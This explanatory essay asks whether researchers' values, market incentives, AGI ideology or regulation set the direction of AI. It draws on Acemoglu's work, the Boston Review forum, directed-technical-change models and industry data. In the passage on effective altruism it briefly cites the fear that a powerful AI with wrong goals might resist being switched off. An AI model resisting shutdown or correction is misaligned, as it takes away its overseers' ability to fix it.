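# Can the values of AI researchers and engineers steer AI development? Ideology, incentives and regulation

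## What would it mean for researchers to steer AI?

Companies, universities and governments pay researchers and engineers to build artificial intelligence (AI). These people have beliefs about what the technology is for, and some freedom to choose what they work on. Observers disagree about how much that freedom matters. Some think that choices inside companies shape what the companies build. Others think that money or competition determines what gets built, and that if one engineer objects, another will do the work. The answer matters for regulation, because if the technology sector changed its own priorities, it might achieve some of what would otherwise require law.

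Steering AI can mean influencing its direction, its pace or its uses. Direction is which problems and kinds of system researchers and engineers work on. In *The AI road not taken*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gives the example of schools, where developers have mostly worked on automated grading and other replacements for teaching. They could instead build tools that help teachers adapt lessons to different students in real time. Pace is how fast the whole field moves, and "pacing" means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work and oversight can keep up. Uses are what buyers do with a finished system. For example, the same face-matching software can unlock a phone or identify a protester in a crowd.

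Influence over one of these doesn't necessarily bring influence over the others, and sometimes they conflict. For example, a researcher might join a frontier company (one that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta) to work on safety, and shift the company's direction a little. But if safer models are also easier to sell, the same work may speed the company up.

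### Incentives, ideology and norms

An economic incentive is the expected gain in profit, pay, funding or market position from choosing one line of work over another. For example, according to research by Beraja and colleagues, which the political scientist Ben Ansell summarises in *Acemoglu on AI, Democracy & Liberty*, unrest in China leads the authorities to buy more facial recognition software, and the suppliers then innovate faster. This incentive works even if nobody at those companies has an opinion about dissent.

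An ideology, benign or not, is a shared set of beliefs about what AI is for and where it should lead. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues describe what they consider the dominant ideology, a vision of large autonomous systems that outperform humans in more and more fields. They call it unproductive and dangerous. Acemoglu has since made a similar criticism of the goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.

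A professional norm is a rule of conduct that members of an occupation expect of each other and enforce through reputation, hiring, publication or licensing. AI's most successful norm is probably benchmarking, which means scoring a method by its predictive accuracy on example datasets. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), researchers and their funders treated AI as a basic science from the 1950s to the late 1980s and judged progress by peer review and theoretical consensus. That approach failed and funding shrank. The US government then turned the field towards tasks of military and commercial interest, with progress measured by benchmarks.

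Benchmarking also shows that these forces are hard to separate, since a funder's money helped create what later became an ordinary expectation among colleagues. Individual motives are no easier to separate. Someone who sincerely believes that AGI will benefit everyone may also own shares in a company trying to build it. The informative cases are therefore those where motives conflict, such as when people turn down pay or a company turns down revenue.

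### How one person's values could reach the technology

Two of the routes have standard names from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which argued that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Complaints have more influence when the complainer could credibly leave, but if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first and the organisation loses its best critics. In Hirschman's account, loyalty keeps some of those critics in the organisation long enough to argue.

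Exit and voice are options only for people who already work somewhere and have something to object to. Researchers and engineers can also act on their values earlier, when they choose a problem or an employer, and more widely, by starting a company or establishing a norm.

| Route | What it could change | What would cancel the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Direction: a neglected question gets attention | Nobody provides the computing power or money to take the answer further |
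| Choosing an employer | Direction and pace: skill moves between companies | The company that loses out hires someone equally good |
| Refusing a task | One product or one use | A colleague does the task |
| Speaking up (voice) | Any decision that a manager can still reverse | Managers listen and carry on |
| Leaving (exit) | The company's pace and its reputation | A replacement arrives, and the company has one critic fewer |
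| Founding a company | Direction, if the new company builds something different | Investors and customers push it towards the same products |
| Setting a norm | Direction, pace or uses across many companies | Enough skilled people ignore the norm |

Replacement explains most of the right-hand column. The effect of a refusal is the difference between the person who refuses and whoever does the work instead. If the replacement is nine-tenths as productive, the project loses a tenth of one engineer's output, plus the weeks the company spent hiring. Similarly, if one company drops a product and a rival ships an equivalent two months later, the world goes without it for two months. Refusal matters much more when the skill is rare, and it matters more when a norm supports it, because potential replacements then refuse too.

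However, researchers bring only one of the things that AI needs, their technical expertise. In Literary Hub's *The story of humans versus machines*, the economist Maximilian Kasy lists it alongside data, computing infrastructure and energy. Kasy points out that somebody has to choose the objective that an AI system optimises, such as clicks on an advertisement. In a capitalist society, Kasy argues, the owners of capital typically make that choice, even though an engineer types it in.

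Researchers do have an advantage of timing. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (2018) describes the view that innovation increasingly outpaces laws and regulations. (This "pacing problem" is a lag in the law, not a deliberate slowdown of technology.) The related Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, but hard to change by the time they are clear. Researchers are present at the early stage, though they aren't necessarily better than regulators at foreseeing the effects.

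### The *Redesigning AI* forum

In 2021 the American magazine Boston Review ran a forum on whether anyone could redirect AI, with a lead essay by Acemoglu, in *Redesigning AI*, and ten responses. Acemoglu argued that most AI research went into automating jobs and monitoring people, while work that would make employees more productive was neglected. In Acemoglu's view this was not inevitable, but the market would not correct it, because companies ignore externalities (costs and benefits that fall on people other than those who make the decision) and researchers tend to follow whichever approach is ahead. Acemoglu also argued that innovation responds to norms as well as to money, because what researchers find acceptable or exciting does not depend only on reward.

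The essay proposed three ways to steer AI: government policy, a change of norms in the field, and democratic oversight. In *Technology and inequality in the past and the future*, Acemoglu (2023) explained them using the example of clean energy. Governments learned to measure the carbon that different activities emit. Some then taxed and limited emissions. They also funded research into solar, wind and geothermal power, which Acemoglu judged more effective. Meanwhile, households became willing to pay more for electric cars, employees pressed their companies to pollute less, and voters demanded that governments act.

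For AI, policy changes would start with the US tax code, which taxes labour heavily while in effect subsidising machines and software. The government would then direct public research money towards applications that create new tasks for people. These are hard to tell apart from applications that merely automate, so Acemoglu suggests using the labour share, the part of the value a firm adds that goes to its workers, which falls with automation and rises with new tasks. But he wants guidelines in place before the research starts, and the labour share changes only after firms have adopted the technology, so officials would have to extrapolate from earlier cases.

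Acemoglu argues that AI researchers should adopt new norms and become more sensitive to the social consequences of their work, like the many nuclear physicists who would not work on weapons. But he expects much of the pressure for this change to come from outside the profession. Society has to agree on which applications do harm, and researchers may then feel pressure from family and friends. In the lecture, he also conceded that neither new norms nor democratic oversight was imminent.

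Several respondents doubted that researchers' norms could steer AI. Kate Crawford, in Boston Review's *Between Dystopia and Utopia*, objected that hundreds of AI researchers had already pointed to surveillance, discrimination and labour exploitation. Research was not sufficient, Crawford wrote, "as commercial directives are set elsewhere". Crawford also questioned whether AI that complements workers is the right goal. At an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, robots nominally complement human labour by bringing goods for people to sort. Crawford met many workers there in knee supports and wrist guards, and others who skipped meals and bathroom breaks to keep up with the required rate. Crawford doubted that law alone would be enough either, because Facebook's dispute with the Australian government over media bargaining rules suggested that some companies would rather switch off a service than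 accept interference.

Andrea Dehlendorf and Ryan Gerety argue in their Boston Review response that without structural change, "no amount of AI ethics or corporate good will" would reverse the trend. During the pandemic, Amazon announced that its warehouse cameras would detect whether workers were keeping their distance. Dehlendorf and Gerety report that the company promptly used the monitoring to discipline workers. An engineer on that project could have had excellent motives but no say in how the system was used. Dehlendorf and Gerety propose enforceable rights for the workers affected. The editors' introduction to Boston Review's *Redesigning AI* notes that some respondents expected no change in norms until workers had a say in decisions.

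The economist Daniel Susskind worried in Boston Review that the measures in Acemoglu's plan might fail even when combined. Climate policy includes both mitigation and adaptation, but he saw only mitigation in the plan. If 15 or 20 per cent of people ended up without work, governments would need redistribution or guaranteed jobs, whatever researchers had tried to do.

Kasy, who co-wrote one of the ten responses, firmly supported democratic oversight. In *Democratic control of the means of prediction*, Kasy (2022) strongly agreed with Acemoglu and called for public control over who defines an AI system's objective, who owns the data and who runs the optimisation. The economist David Autor (2026), reviewing Kasy's later book, describes some of the mechanisms Kasy has in mind, including sortition, in which citizens drawn by lot deliberate as a jury does, and liquid democracy, in which people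 can lend their vote on a given subject to someone they trust. Kasy wants more than consultation, because companies tend to overrule it once it conflicts with concentrated interests.

Ansell, who was not part of the forum, doubted each lever. Investment policy would struggle to win votes, in Ansell's view, because its costs come now and its benefits come later, mostly to the young, who are politically weak. Oversight needs international cooperation, which is scarce. On better norms, Ansell asked, "What is the lever?" Benchmarking offers a partial answer, because in that case a government did change what a research field expected of its members. But the government also offered money, and the new standard helped researchers show progress. It is harder to persuade researchers to accept a norm that requires them to give something up.

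Acemoglu has continued to argue for redirecting AI. *Will we squander the AI opportunity* (2025), a commentary in The Jakarta Post, called for policy to favour "pro-human" AI. It added that regulation would not be enough and that technologists had to work with democratic institutions. It also said European companies could show that alternatives to the Silicon Valley model exist. In *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*, Acemoglu (2026) again argued for a change of direction, now using the term "pro-worker AI".

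### Technological determinism

The opposing view is technological determinism. *Technological Determinism*, a university wiki entry from Middlebury, describes the strong form as the view that technology develops along a predictable path beyond any cultural or political influence, and then organises society around its own further development. If that were right, researchers could not steer AI.

Few scholars defend the strong form of technological determinism. According to EBSCO's *Technological determinism*, opponents reply that people's desires drive development, as when companies develop drugs because patients want treatment. The history of benchmarking is also evidence against the strong form, but it isn't decisive, because a determinist can answer that the winning methods would have won anyway, a few years later. Acemoglu's history is similarly inconclusive. The 2023 lecture dates a turn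 towards automation to around 1980 and attributes it to policy, weaker unions and a few dominant companies, but acknowledges that digital technology may simply have made automation easier.

Competitive determinism is harder to dismiss than the strong form because it is compatible with people having choices. A company can decline a profitable line of work, but a rival that accepts it will earn more, hire more and grow. After some years, the industry consists mostly of companies that accepted such work, even if nobody wanted that outcome. The same reasoning applies to engineers competing for jobs and to states competing for military advantage. Unlike the strong form, however, this argument depends on market conditions and rules. It is weaker where a few companies dominate and can afford to forgo some profit, or where customers prefer the more careful supplier, and it mostly fails when one rule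 binds every competitor. A competitive determinist can therefore consistently favour regulation, and often has more reason to do so than someone who relies on individual conscience.

Sarewitz (2023) raises a related objection in a review of *Power and Progress*, in which Acemoglu and Simon Johnson repeatedly insist that past technologies were not inevitable. One of their examples is the canal builder Ferdinand de Lesseps, whose success they attribute to his power to persuade. Sarewitz asks whom Lesseps had to persuade, and the answer is politicians and investors who stood to gain. A different canal was possible in principle, but it would have needed different backers.

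Belief in determinism can also affect how technology develops. Dotson (2015) describes an "antidemocratic slant" in the idea and examines how people come to see certain technologies as unavoidable. An engineer who is sure that refusal is pointless will not refuse, and if enough colleagues agree, the prediction comes true even without competitive pressure.

### What each view predicts

These positions disagree about things that one can observe.

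- If values steer AI, companies with similar investors and customers but differently minded staff should build noticeably different things, and keep doing so for years. Work that staff refuse should stop, shrink or arrive late across the industry, and not only at their own company.
- If incentives steer it, effort should move when prices, subsidies or buyers change, and what researchers say they value should predict little. Companies with unusual missions should come to resemble their competitors as they take the same kind of money.
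- If competitive determinism is right, refused work should soon reappear at a rival, and companies that hold back should lose staff, customers or funding. Restraint should last only where competition is weak or a common rule applies.
- If the strong form is right, similar systems should appear in a similar order under very different laws and cultures, and regulation should fail along with conscience.

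Crawford, Dehlendorf and Gerety would also expect organised workers to win concessions that lone objectors cannot, and companies to give way first on minor issues.

Real cases are rarely so easy to classify. Suppose a company drops a military contract after its engineers protest, and a competitor takes it over. Whether this supports competitive determinism depends on what the competitor delivered. If its system worked just as well and came on time, the protest changed only which company built it. But if the system came two years late at twice the price, the protest had a large effect.

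## How do economic incentives set the direction of AI research?

Economists have studied whether research effort in medicine, energy, farming and manufacturing changes with prices, subsidies and buyers. Their standard theory of why it would is directed technical change, which is about the kinds of improvement inventors pursue rather than how many they make.

### Directed technical change

In *Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2002) describes a simple model in which inventors can improve either of two technologies and choose the more profitable one. For example, a software developer might choose between a tool for warehouse workers and a tool for nurses. Hospitals will buy more of the nursing tool if the care nurses provide with it sells for a high price. They will also buy more if they have more nurses to equip, and the developer can supply them all after inventing the tool once. The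 expected profit from the tool therefore depends on both the price of the care and the size of the market.

If the developer can charge the same markup on both tools (the percentage by which a product's price exceeds the cost of supplying one more), the comparison is:

$$\frac{\pi_B}{\pi_A} = \left(\frac{p_B}{p_A}\right)^{1/\beta} \times \frac{L_B}{L_A}$$

Here π is the profit from each tool, p is the price of what workers produce with it, and L is the number of workers who could use it. β is labour's share in production, a number between 0 and 1. The relative profit is the relative number of workers multiplied by the relative price raised to a power greater than one, so a price difference affects profit more than the same percentage difference in the number of workers. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) puts β at 0.22 for American manufacturing. At that value, a 10 per cent higher price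 makes a tool about 54 per cent more profitable, while a 10 per cent larger workforce makes it 10 per cent more profitable.

The two effects often conflict. The price effect draws inventors towards whatever is scarce, because scarce things are expensive, while the market size effect draws them towards whatever is abundant. The market size effect is stronger when buyers can easily switch between the products, because scarcity then barely raises the price. Otherwise, the price effect is stronger.

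Inventors choosing between two technologies don't normally all pick the same one, because as a technology improves, its product gets cheaper and improving it further becomes less profitable. Some inventors then go back to the other technology. But past advances in a technology also make the next ones easier, which is called path dependence. If path dependence is strong enough to outweigh the falling price, every researcher ends up working on whichever technology is ahead and the other stops improving. In Acemoglu's baseline estimates for industrial automation, medicine and cars, path dependence exists but is too weak for this to happen.

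### Evidence from other industries

Drug companies respond strongly to the number of potential customers. As the American baby boomers aged, the market grew first for younger people's medicines and then for older people's. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn estimated that a 1 per cent larger market was associated with about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs. Governments can also prompt research by enlarging a market. US health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants in 1991, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurer for older people, began to pay the full cost of flu vaccines. Amy Finkelstein found that after these and a similar change, clinical trials of the vaccines concerned became 2.5 times as likely. She found no rise in patents. Acemoglu suggests this may be because the scientific knowledge already existed, in which case the money mostly led companies to finish work that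 was already possible.

A study of household appliances separates the direction of technological change from its pace. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins used data on air conditioners and gas water heaters from Sears-Roebuck catalogues published between 1957 and 1993. When energy prices rose, the models on sale became more efficient, but the overall amount of technological change did not increase significantly. Higher prices seem to have moved engineers from other kinds of improvement to energy efficiency.

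During the American Civil War, the Union navy cut off British mills' supply of American cotton. The mills turned to Indian cotton, which their spinning machines could not handle. Walker Hanlon documented a burst of patents for spinning machinery but no similar rise in weaving patents, since the type of cotton mattered less in weaving.

The closest evidence to AI comes from industrial automation. Countries whose workforces are ageing have fewer people for manual work, which makes robots more valuable. Using data from 66 countries, Acemoglu estimated that 1 per cent more ageing eventually shifts the balance of patents by 1.14 per cent towards automation. Conversely, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues reported that companies patented less automation technology after Germany's Hartz reforms weakened workers' protections.

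Market size measures spending power, so inventors tend to neglect people with little money. Medical research responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. Plant breeders develop crops that resist the pests of America and Europe, and these crops do poorly elsewhere. Moscona and Sastry estimated that better-targeted research could raise the world's agricultural output by about 58 per cent.

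I expect AI researchers' effort to follow money too, but these studies don't show how closely. They measure patents, trials and products across whole industries, so a minority of inventors could have ignored the money without changing the averages much.

### When the most profitable direction is the wrong one

Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that economic theory does not support the common assumption that research that follows profit will end up roughly where it is most useful. Under the idealised conditions of the "invisible hand" theorem, markets use a society's existing resources efficiently, but the theorem does not cover the choice of what to invent.

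The most profitable direction for AI research can be worth less to society than an alternative. In an invented example, direction A is worth 100 to society and its developer captures 60 per cent of that, or 60. Direction B is worth 150, but its developer captures only 30 per cent, or 45. If both cost the same to develop, a company that wants profit chooses A, and society gets 50 less than it would from B. A subsidy of more than 15 for B, or a tax of more than 15 on A, would make B more profitable.

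A company could also choose B out of conviction, at a cost to itself of 15. Values can in this way have the same effect as a subsidy. But the company bears the cost every time it makes such a choice, and a rival can then build A and collect the 60.

The subsidy has a weakness too, because officials have to know what B is worth. If B were actually worth only 90 to society, and its maker still expected 45, the same subsidy would leave society 10 worse off.

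Makers capture different shares for several reasons, one of which is externalities. People who lose a job typically earn about 15 per cent less afterwards. Acemoglu treats this as a sign that the old job was worth that much more to them than the time they gave up for it. An employer who automates the job saves the whole wage, but society saves only about 85 per cent of it, because the rest was a benefit that the worker loses. Korinek adds that jobs provide status, structure and company, which nobody can buy separately, and that families and communities share the loss.

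Markups also vary between products. In Acemoglu's estimates for American health companies, the makers of treatments for existing disease charge 170 per cent more than the cost of supplying one more unit, while companies that specialise in prevention charge 46 per cent more. The fixed term of patents widens the gap. Budish, Roin and Williams found that it strongly favours late-stage cancer treatments over early treatment and prevention. By the same logic, an AI company would rather sell to banks than to state schools if banks will pay far more than the service costs to run, even if the schools would benefit more.

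Taxes can affect whether employers use people or machines. Suppose a worker costs 100 and a machine that does the same job costs 105. If the government adds a tax of 10 to the wage but not to the machine, the employer buys the machine, even though it uses more resources. Klinova's *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity* lists other policies that favour labour-saving AI without mentioning AI. Low interest rates make machines and software cheaper to finance. Limits on immigration make workers scarcer in ageing countries, which encourages automation, and the technology then spreads to countries with too few jobs for their young people. Klinova also cites a warning by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo about "so-so" technologies, which displace workers but barely raise productivity. These save employers money without making the economy much richer, so few new jobs appear elsewhere.

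Path dependence makes all of these distortions last longer. If a tax break gives one technology an early lead, researchers will find it easier to make further progress on that technology, and they may keep working on it after the tax break ends.

Korinek also asks why people's ethical values don't correct the market more often, and gives three reasons that apply well to AI companies:

- People are more careful about harming a neighbour than about doing a little harm to everyone, and new technologies mostly do the second kind.
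- A price is a single clear number, while ethical considerations are many and vague, so prices tend to win in a meeting.
- People disagree about what is wrong, and whoever objects least takes the business. Korinek attributes to cynical economists the phrase "comparative advantage in immorality".

The last of these is the competitive determinist's argument. But prices can also reflect customers' ethical values. If enough customers insist on eggs from well-treated hens, farmers will supply them, provided customers can find out how the hens live. Buyers of AI often lack comparable information about what they are buying.

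### Is there too much automation?

Acemoglu's claim that companies automate too much depends on the size of these distortions, which *Distorted Innovation* estimates for three areas. The middle column of the table shows how far the socially best ratio of one technology to the other is below the market ratio.

| Area | Best ratio compared with the market's | Loss of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Automation against other production technology | 18 per cent lower | About 1 per cent of consumption |
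| Treatment against prevention | 55 to 57 per cent lower | 5 to 6 per cent of health care consumption |
| Fossil-fuel against clean technology, counting only damage to the US | 43 to 56 per cent lower | 2 to 3 per cent of consumption |

The automation figure starts from a small externality of 0.07, on a scale where 0 means no external harm and a value close to 1 means that society should all but abandon the technology. Acemoglu gets this number by combining the 15 per cent loss of earnings with estimates of how many jobs robots displace. Path dependence and easy substitution then amplify the 7 per cent into an 18 per cent error in direction. Welfare falls by only about 1 per cent, because the extra automation is still useful and society loses only the difference between it and something slightly better. On the more cautious assumption that only half of workers earn more than their time is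 worth to them, the loss is 0.2 per cent.

I think these numbers are the best available challenge to the stronger versions of Acemoglu's own argument. If they are right, automation is the least urgent of the three problems. However, they are uncertain in both directions, and Acemoglu asks readers to treat them with "ample caution". Other reasonable statistical choices give a best ratio as much as 66 per cent below the market's, and a separate dataset of about 1,150 firms implies losses of 2 to 3 per cent. The estimates leave out inequality and political effects, which Acemoglu considers important but hard to measure. They also rely on patents from 1986 to 2015, so they mainly concern robots and provide little evidence about AI that can write software.

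Employment data offer another test of the claim of excessive automation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, found no large-scale job losses in overall employment figures. But the number of employed software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent since 2024, and a third of organisations expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. Steady overall employment is only limited evidence against the claim, because a different direction for AI could still have produced better jobs and higher wages. The fall among young developers is not conclusive evidence for the claim, because companies also hire fewer juniors for reasons unrelated to AI.

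Other critics accept that the market makes mistakes but expect governments to make worse ones. The science writer Matt Ridley argues that innovation proceeds by small cumulative steps and suffers when governments try to direct it, and states have often backed the wrong industry. Acemoglu partly agrees. In *Distorted Innovation*, companies and scientists do the experimenting, and the government corrects only what it can measure, such as pollution or unusual markups, so it does not have to guess which technology will succeed.

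It is difficult to measure whether AI helps workers or replaces them. Klinova gives the example of self-driving technology, which replaces drivers on ordinary roads but also lets people reach places too dangerous for a human driver. Early research can lead to either use. A subsidy for AI that helps workers would also attract companies that merely describe their products that way, as some sellers of workplace surveillance already do. Klinova proposes that companies disclose their effect on the demand for labour and on job quality, and that independent surveys ask workers about the systems they use. Without checks like these, officials could end up subsidising AI that doesn't help workers.

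### How money reaches the laboratory

Most researchers experience economic incentives through the jobs on offer, the computers they can use and the results they are allowed to publish, rather than by comparing the expected profits of two technologies.

Computing costs rule out some research regardless of researchers' values. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) describes these costs as prohibitive for academic laboratories working alone. Nur Ahmed, an MIT researcher who studied industry's growing influence on the field, found that many academics had given up lines of research because they lacked the computing power and engineers to compete with companies, according to a 2023 press report excerpted in beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*. Ahmed's co-author Neil Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were getting "priced out".

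Companies now build nearly all the leading systems. Of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, companies made 87, companies and universities jointly made five, and universities alone made one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42. The list comes from the research group Epoch AI, which selects models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or citations, so it doesn't cover every model. A university researcher with a strong view about what AI should be for can therefore write papers about it, but usually can't build a leading model that reflects it.

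Outsiders can study the companies' models, but only on the companies' terms. The most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 models, was an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their most resource-intensive models or how long they trained them. Companies have a commercial reason to withhold such details, since rivals can copy what they publish, but withholding them also stops outsiders from reproducing results or checking claims about safety.

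Publication figures fit this explanation. Universities still wrote 68 per cent of AI papers in 2024, against 11.5 per cent for companies. *Who is leading in AI?* cited research showing that papers with a company author received about twice as many citations as others. But the number of company papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024, even as companies' share of notable models grew. Companies may be choosing not to publish their best work, though the 2024 figure could still rise as citations accumulate.

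The job market for new AI PhDs looks less tilted towards companies than it did a few years ago. In the US and Canada, 21 per cent of new AI PhDs went to companies in 2004 and almost 70 per cent in 2020. Counting only graduates who went into industry, academia or government, the share reached 77 per cent in 2022 and then fell to 65 per cent in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. It fell because universities hired more new PhDs, 145 in 2024 compared with 79 in 2022, while company hiring barely changed, from 280 to 288. The data do not show whether the additional graduates who went to universities preferred academic work or failed to get an offer from a company.

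Large investments fund the jobs and computers. Private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China, according to a Quartz article on Stanford's report. The comparison understates China's spending because government funds there have put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies since 2000.

By March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points, which suggests that developers in both countries were pursuing similar abilities. If the source of money determined the direction of research in detail, one might expect the American and Chinese funding systems to produce quite different AI. A technological determinist would see the similarity as evidence that AI follows a fixed path of development, but it could also arise because Chinese and American companies read each other's papers and compete for some of the same customers.

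### How much does profit leave open?

The explanation so far assumes that companies can estimate what each research direction would earn. Drug companies often can, because they know roughly how many people have the disease a new drug would treat. Estimates for frontier AI differ so much that beliefs can decide which direction a company takes.

Suppose that one line of research will certainly earn 60, while another will earn 1,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Two founders who both want to maximise profit may choose differently. One who gives the second line a 10 per cent chance of success values it at 100 and chooses it, while one who gives it a 3 per cent chance values it at 30 and takes the safe 60. If nobody has tried anything similar, there is no track record to show which of them is right, so the choice depends on what the founders believe and whether they can persuade investors.

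Acemoglu's model includes a term for how productive research in each direction will be, which companies could misjudge. A whole industry might believe that only one path is feasible, or researchers might crowd into the problems that bring the most prestige. Acemoglu leaves these effects out of the estimates because it is hard to tell in advance whether enthusiasm for an untried idea is a fad.

Patient investors give founders more freedom to act on their beliefs. A company that has to break even every year soon finds out whether customers want its product. Investors have funded frontier AI companies through years of losses, which postpones that test and lets founders pursue a distant goal in the meantime. But these investors expect to make money eventually, and a founder who openly planned to give up most of the profit would find it much harder to raise the next round.

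Companies in the same market have also made different choices. Some sell access through an API, while others publish a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) for anyone to download and run. Technical strategies also differ. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, performs about as well on several benchmarks as Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Its developers achieved this largely by selecting and cleaning the training data.

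Some of this variety comes from commercial incentives rather than values. Companies often sell something different to avoid competing on price, and a company that is behind its competitors may give its model away because it has few paying customers to lose.

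## Does ideology shape what gets built, or only justify it?

When nobody can estimate what a line of research will earn, founders and investors have to act on what they believe. Several critics of the AI industry think the belief that AGI is the field's proper goal has drawn researchers away from more useful work. The alternative view is that companies build what they expect to sell, and that talk of AGI mostly helps them recruit staff and raise money.

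### The claim that AGI steers the field

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, ask why companies build so few tools that make workers' skills more valuable. Their first answer is economic. Managers want to cut costs, and some will automate even when it lowers output. Suppose a firm produces 100, of which skilled staff receive 60 and shareholders 40. If machines would reduce output to 95 but let the firm cut its wage bill to 45, shareholders would get 50, so the manager has a reason to automate. Developers then supply what these managers want to buy.

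Their second answer is ideology. They describe computer science as "gripped by an ideological vision" that treats AGI as the highest possible pursuit. They think this vision affects where firms, researchers and funding agencies put their effort, but does not determine what is technically feasible.

A belief in AGI can change what gets built through an ordinary profit calculation. Suppose a tool for electricians costs 50 to build and would earn 20 a year. A company that expects to sell it for five years expects a profit of 50. A company that expects AGI to make the tool obsolete in two years expects to lose 10, so it doesn't build it. Both companies want profit and face the same customers. Acemoglu and his co-authors doubt that AGI is close, but they accept that companies that think it is may see little point in such tools.

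Their evidence for the ideological part is thin. They "suspect" that the vision of AGI shapes the technology's path, and they call their view that firms are neglecting pro-worker tools an informal assessment. Acemoglu said in Axios' *Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI* that researchers modelled AI on the human brain from the beginning. Other people, including the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider, proposed machines that would complement humans, but the AI community "never got on board". Licklider hoped in 1960 for a close partnership between human brains and computers.

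Siddarth and colleagues tried to identify the ideology from the stated goals of OpenAI, of DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis and of Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook's AI laboratory. They found two shared commitments: competing with human abilities and making machines autonomous. They argue that these lead to a third, centralisation. If developers judge a system by how much it does without people, they have a reason to put more resources into the machine and involve fewer people in making it. In their example, Microsoft invested $1 billion through OpenAI in the language model GPT-3, which a staff of about 150 developed.

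In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a paper addressed to the research community, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the goal creates an illusion of agreement, because researchers mean different things by it, and lets researchers put off difficult choices. A researcher who promises a "general" system might mean one that handles many tasks, copes with unfamiliar tasks, or accepts both text and images, and each would call for different work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer many specific goals, with computing power spread more evenly between them.

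One response is to define AGI better. Some researchers have proposed levels of AGI, similar to the standard levels of driving automation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids their objections. But they think the problem is having a single vision for the whole field, which is often why people like AGI as a goal.

They also describe a rival to the ideological explanation, a "goal lottery", in which incentives, circumstances or luck lead a field to adopt a goal that lacks scientific or social merit. AGI could have become the dominant goal this way because it attracted money and attention, even if few researchers were convinced of it.

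### What the people building AI believe

"Ideology" covers several beliefs, and some people hold more than one of them.

The most ambitious belief is that building AGI is the way to create abundance. Demis Hassabis put it as "Solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else." People who hold this belief think a shortage of intelligence limits progress in medicine, energy and most other fields, so a machine that could do the thinking would be worth more than any number of specialised tools.

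Many people who worry about human extinction come from effective altruism. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* describes this as a community that uses reason and evidence to improve the world as much as possible. Its members fund malaria nets as well as research on AI. Those who work on AI fear that developers will build extremely powerful systems without knowing how to make them do what people want. People can switch off and repair a normal program that malfunctions, but a powerful system with the wrong goals might resist. This fear has led people to opposite conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the danger, wants an indefinite pause in research. Others have joined or founded frontier companies because they expect somebody to build the technology and want careful people to do it.

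Accelerationists think delay is the greater danger. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history and believes that people who slow it down share the blame for deaths it could have prevented.

Other people are mainly concerned about competition with China. They expect the leading country in AI to gain a military and economic advantage, and would rather that country be a democracy. They often support safety work at home but oppose their own country slowing down alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, holds this view and is also concerned about catastrophic risk.

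The fifth belief is that AI should be a tool for workers. Acemoglu and his co-authors illustrate it with aircraft maintenance. A developer could build a headset that shows an untrained person which screw to turn, or an assistant that helps a trained mechanic diagnose a fault and learn from unusual cases. The assistant makes the mechanic's knowledge more valuable. It also doesn't have to be right every time, because an expert is checking it. In a simpler example from China, developers added a voice chatbot to a delivery app, and workers with impaired hearing caught up with their colleagues.

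The economist Joshua Gans doubts that pro-worker AI is a clear enough goal. In *WTF is pro-worker AI?*, he writes that he also wants technology that raises welfare and reduces inequality, but could not tell from the proposal what would count as pro-worker. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a similar complaint about AGI.

These beliefs have different implications for what to build and how fast. People who hope for abundance, accelerationists and people worried about China can all support building general systems quickly. Many who fear extinction also expect general systems to be the most important kind, but they disagree about how fast to build them. Only the fifth belief clearly implies building a different kind of product.

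### The dispute over "TESCREAL"

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that most of these beliefs belong to one tradition. They named it TESCREAL, after seven overlapping movements. In Brennan's definitions, which are fairly neutral, these are:

- **Transhumanism**, the belief that people should use technology to enhance human abilities and lengthen life.
- **Extropianism**, the belief that people should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" mind.
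- **Singularitarianism**, the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term.
- **Cosmism**, which is nearly the same as extropianism.
- **Rationalism**, a community founded by Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason and make decisions.
- **Effective altruism**, as described above.
- **Longtermism**, the belief that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

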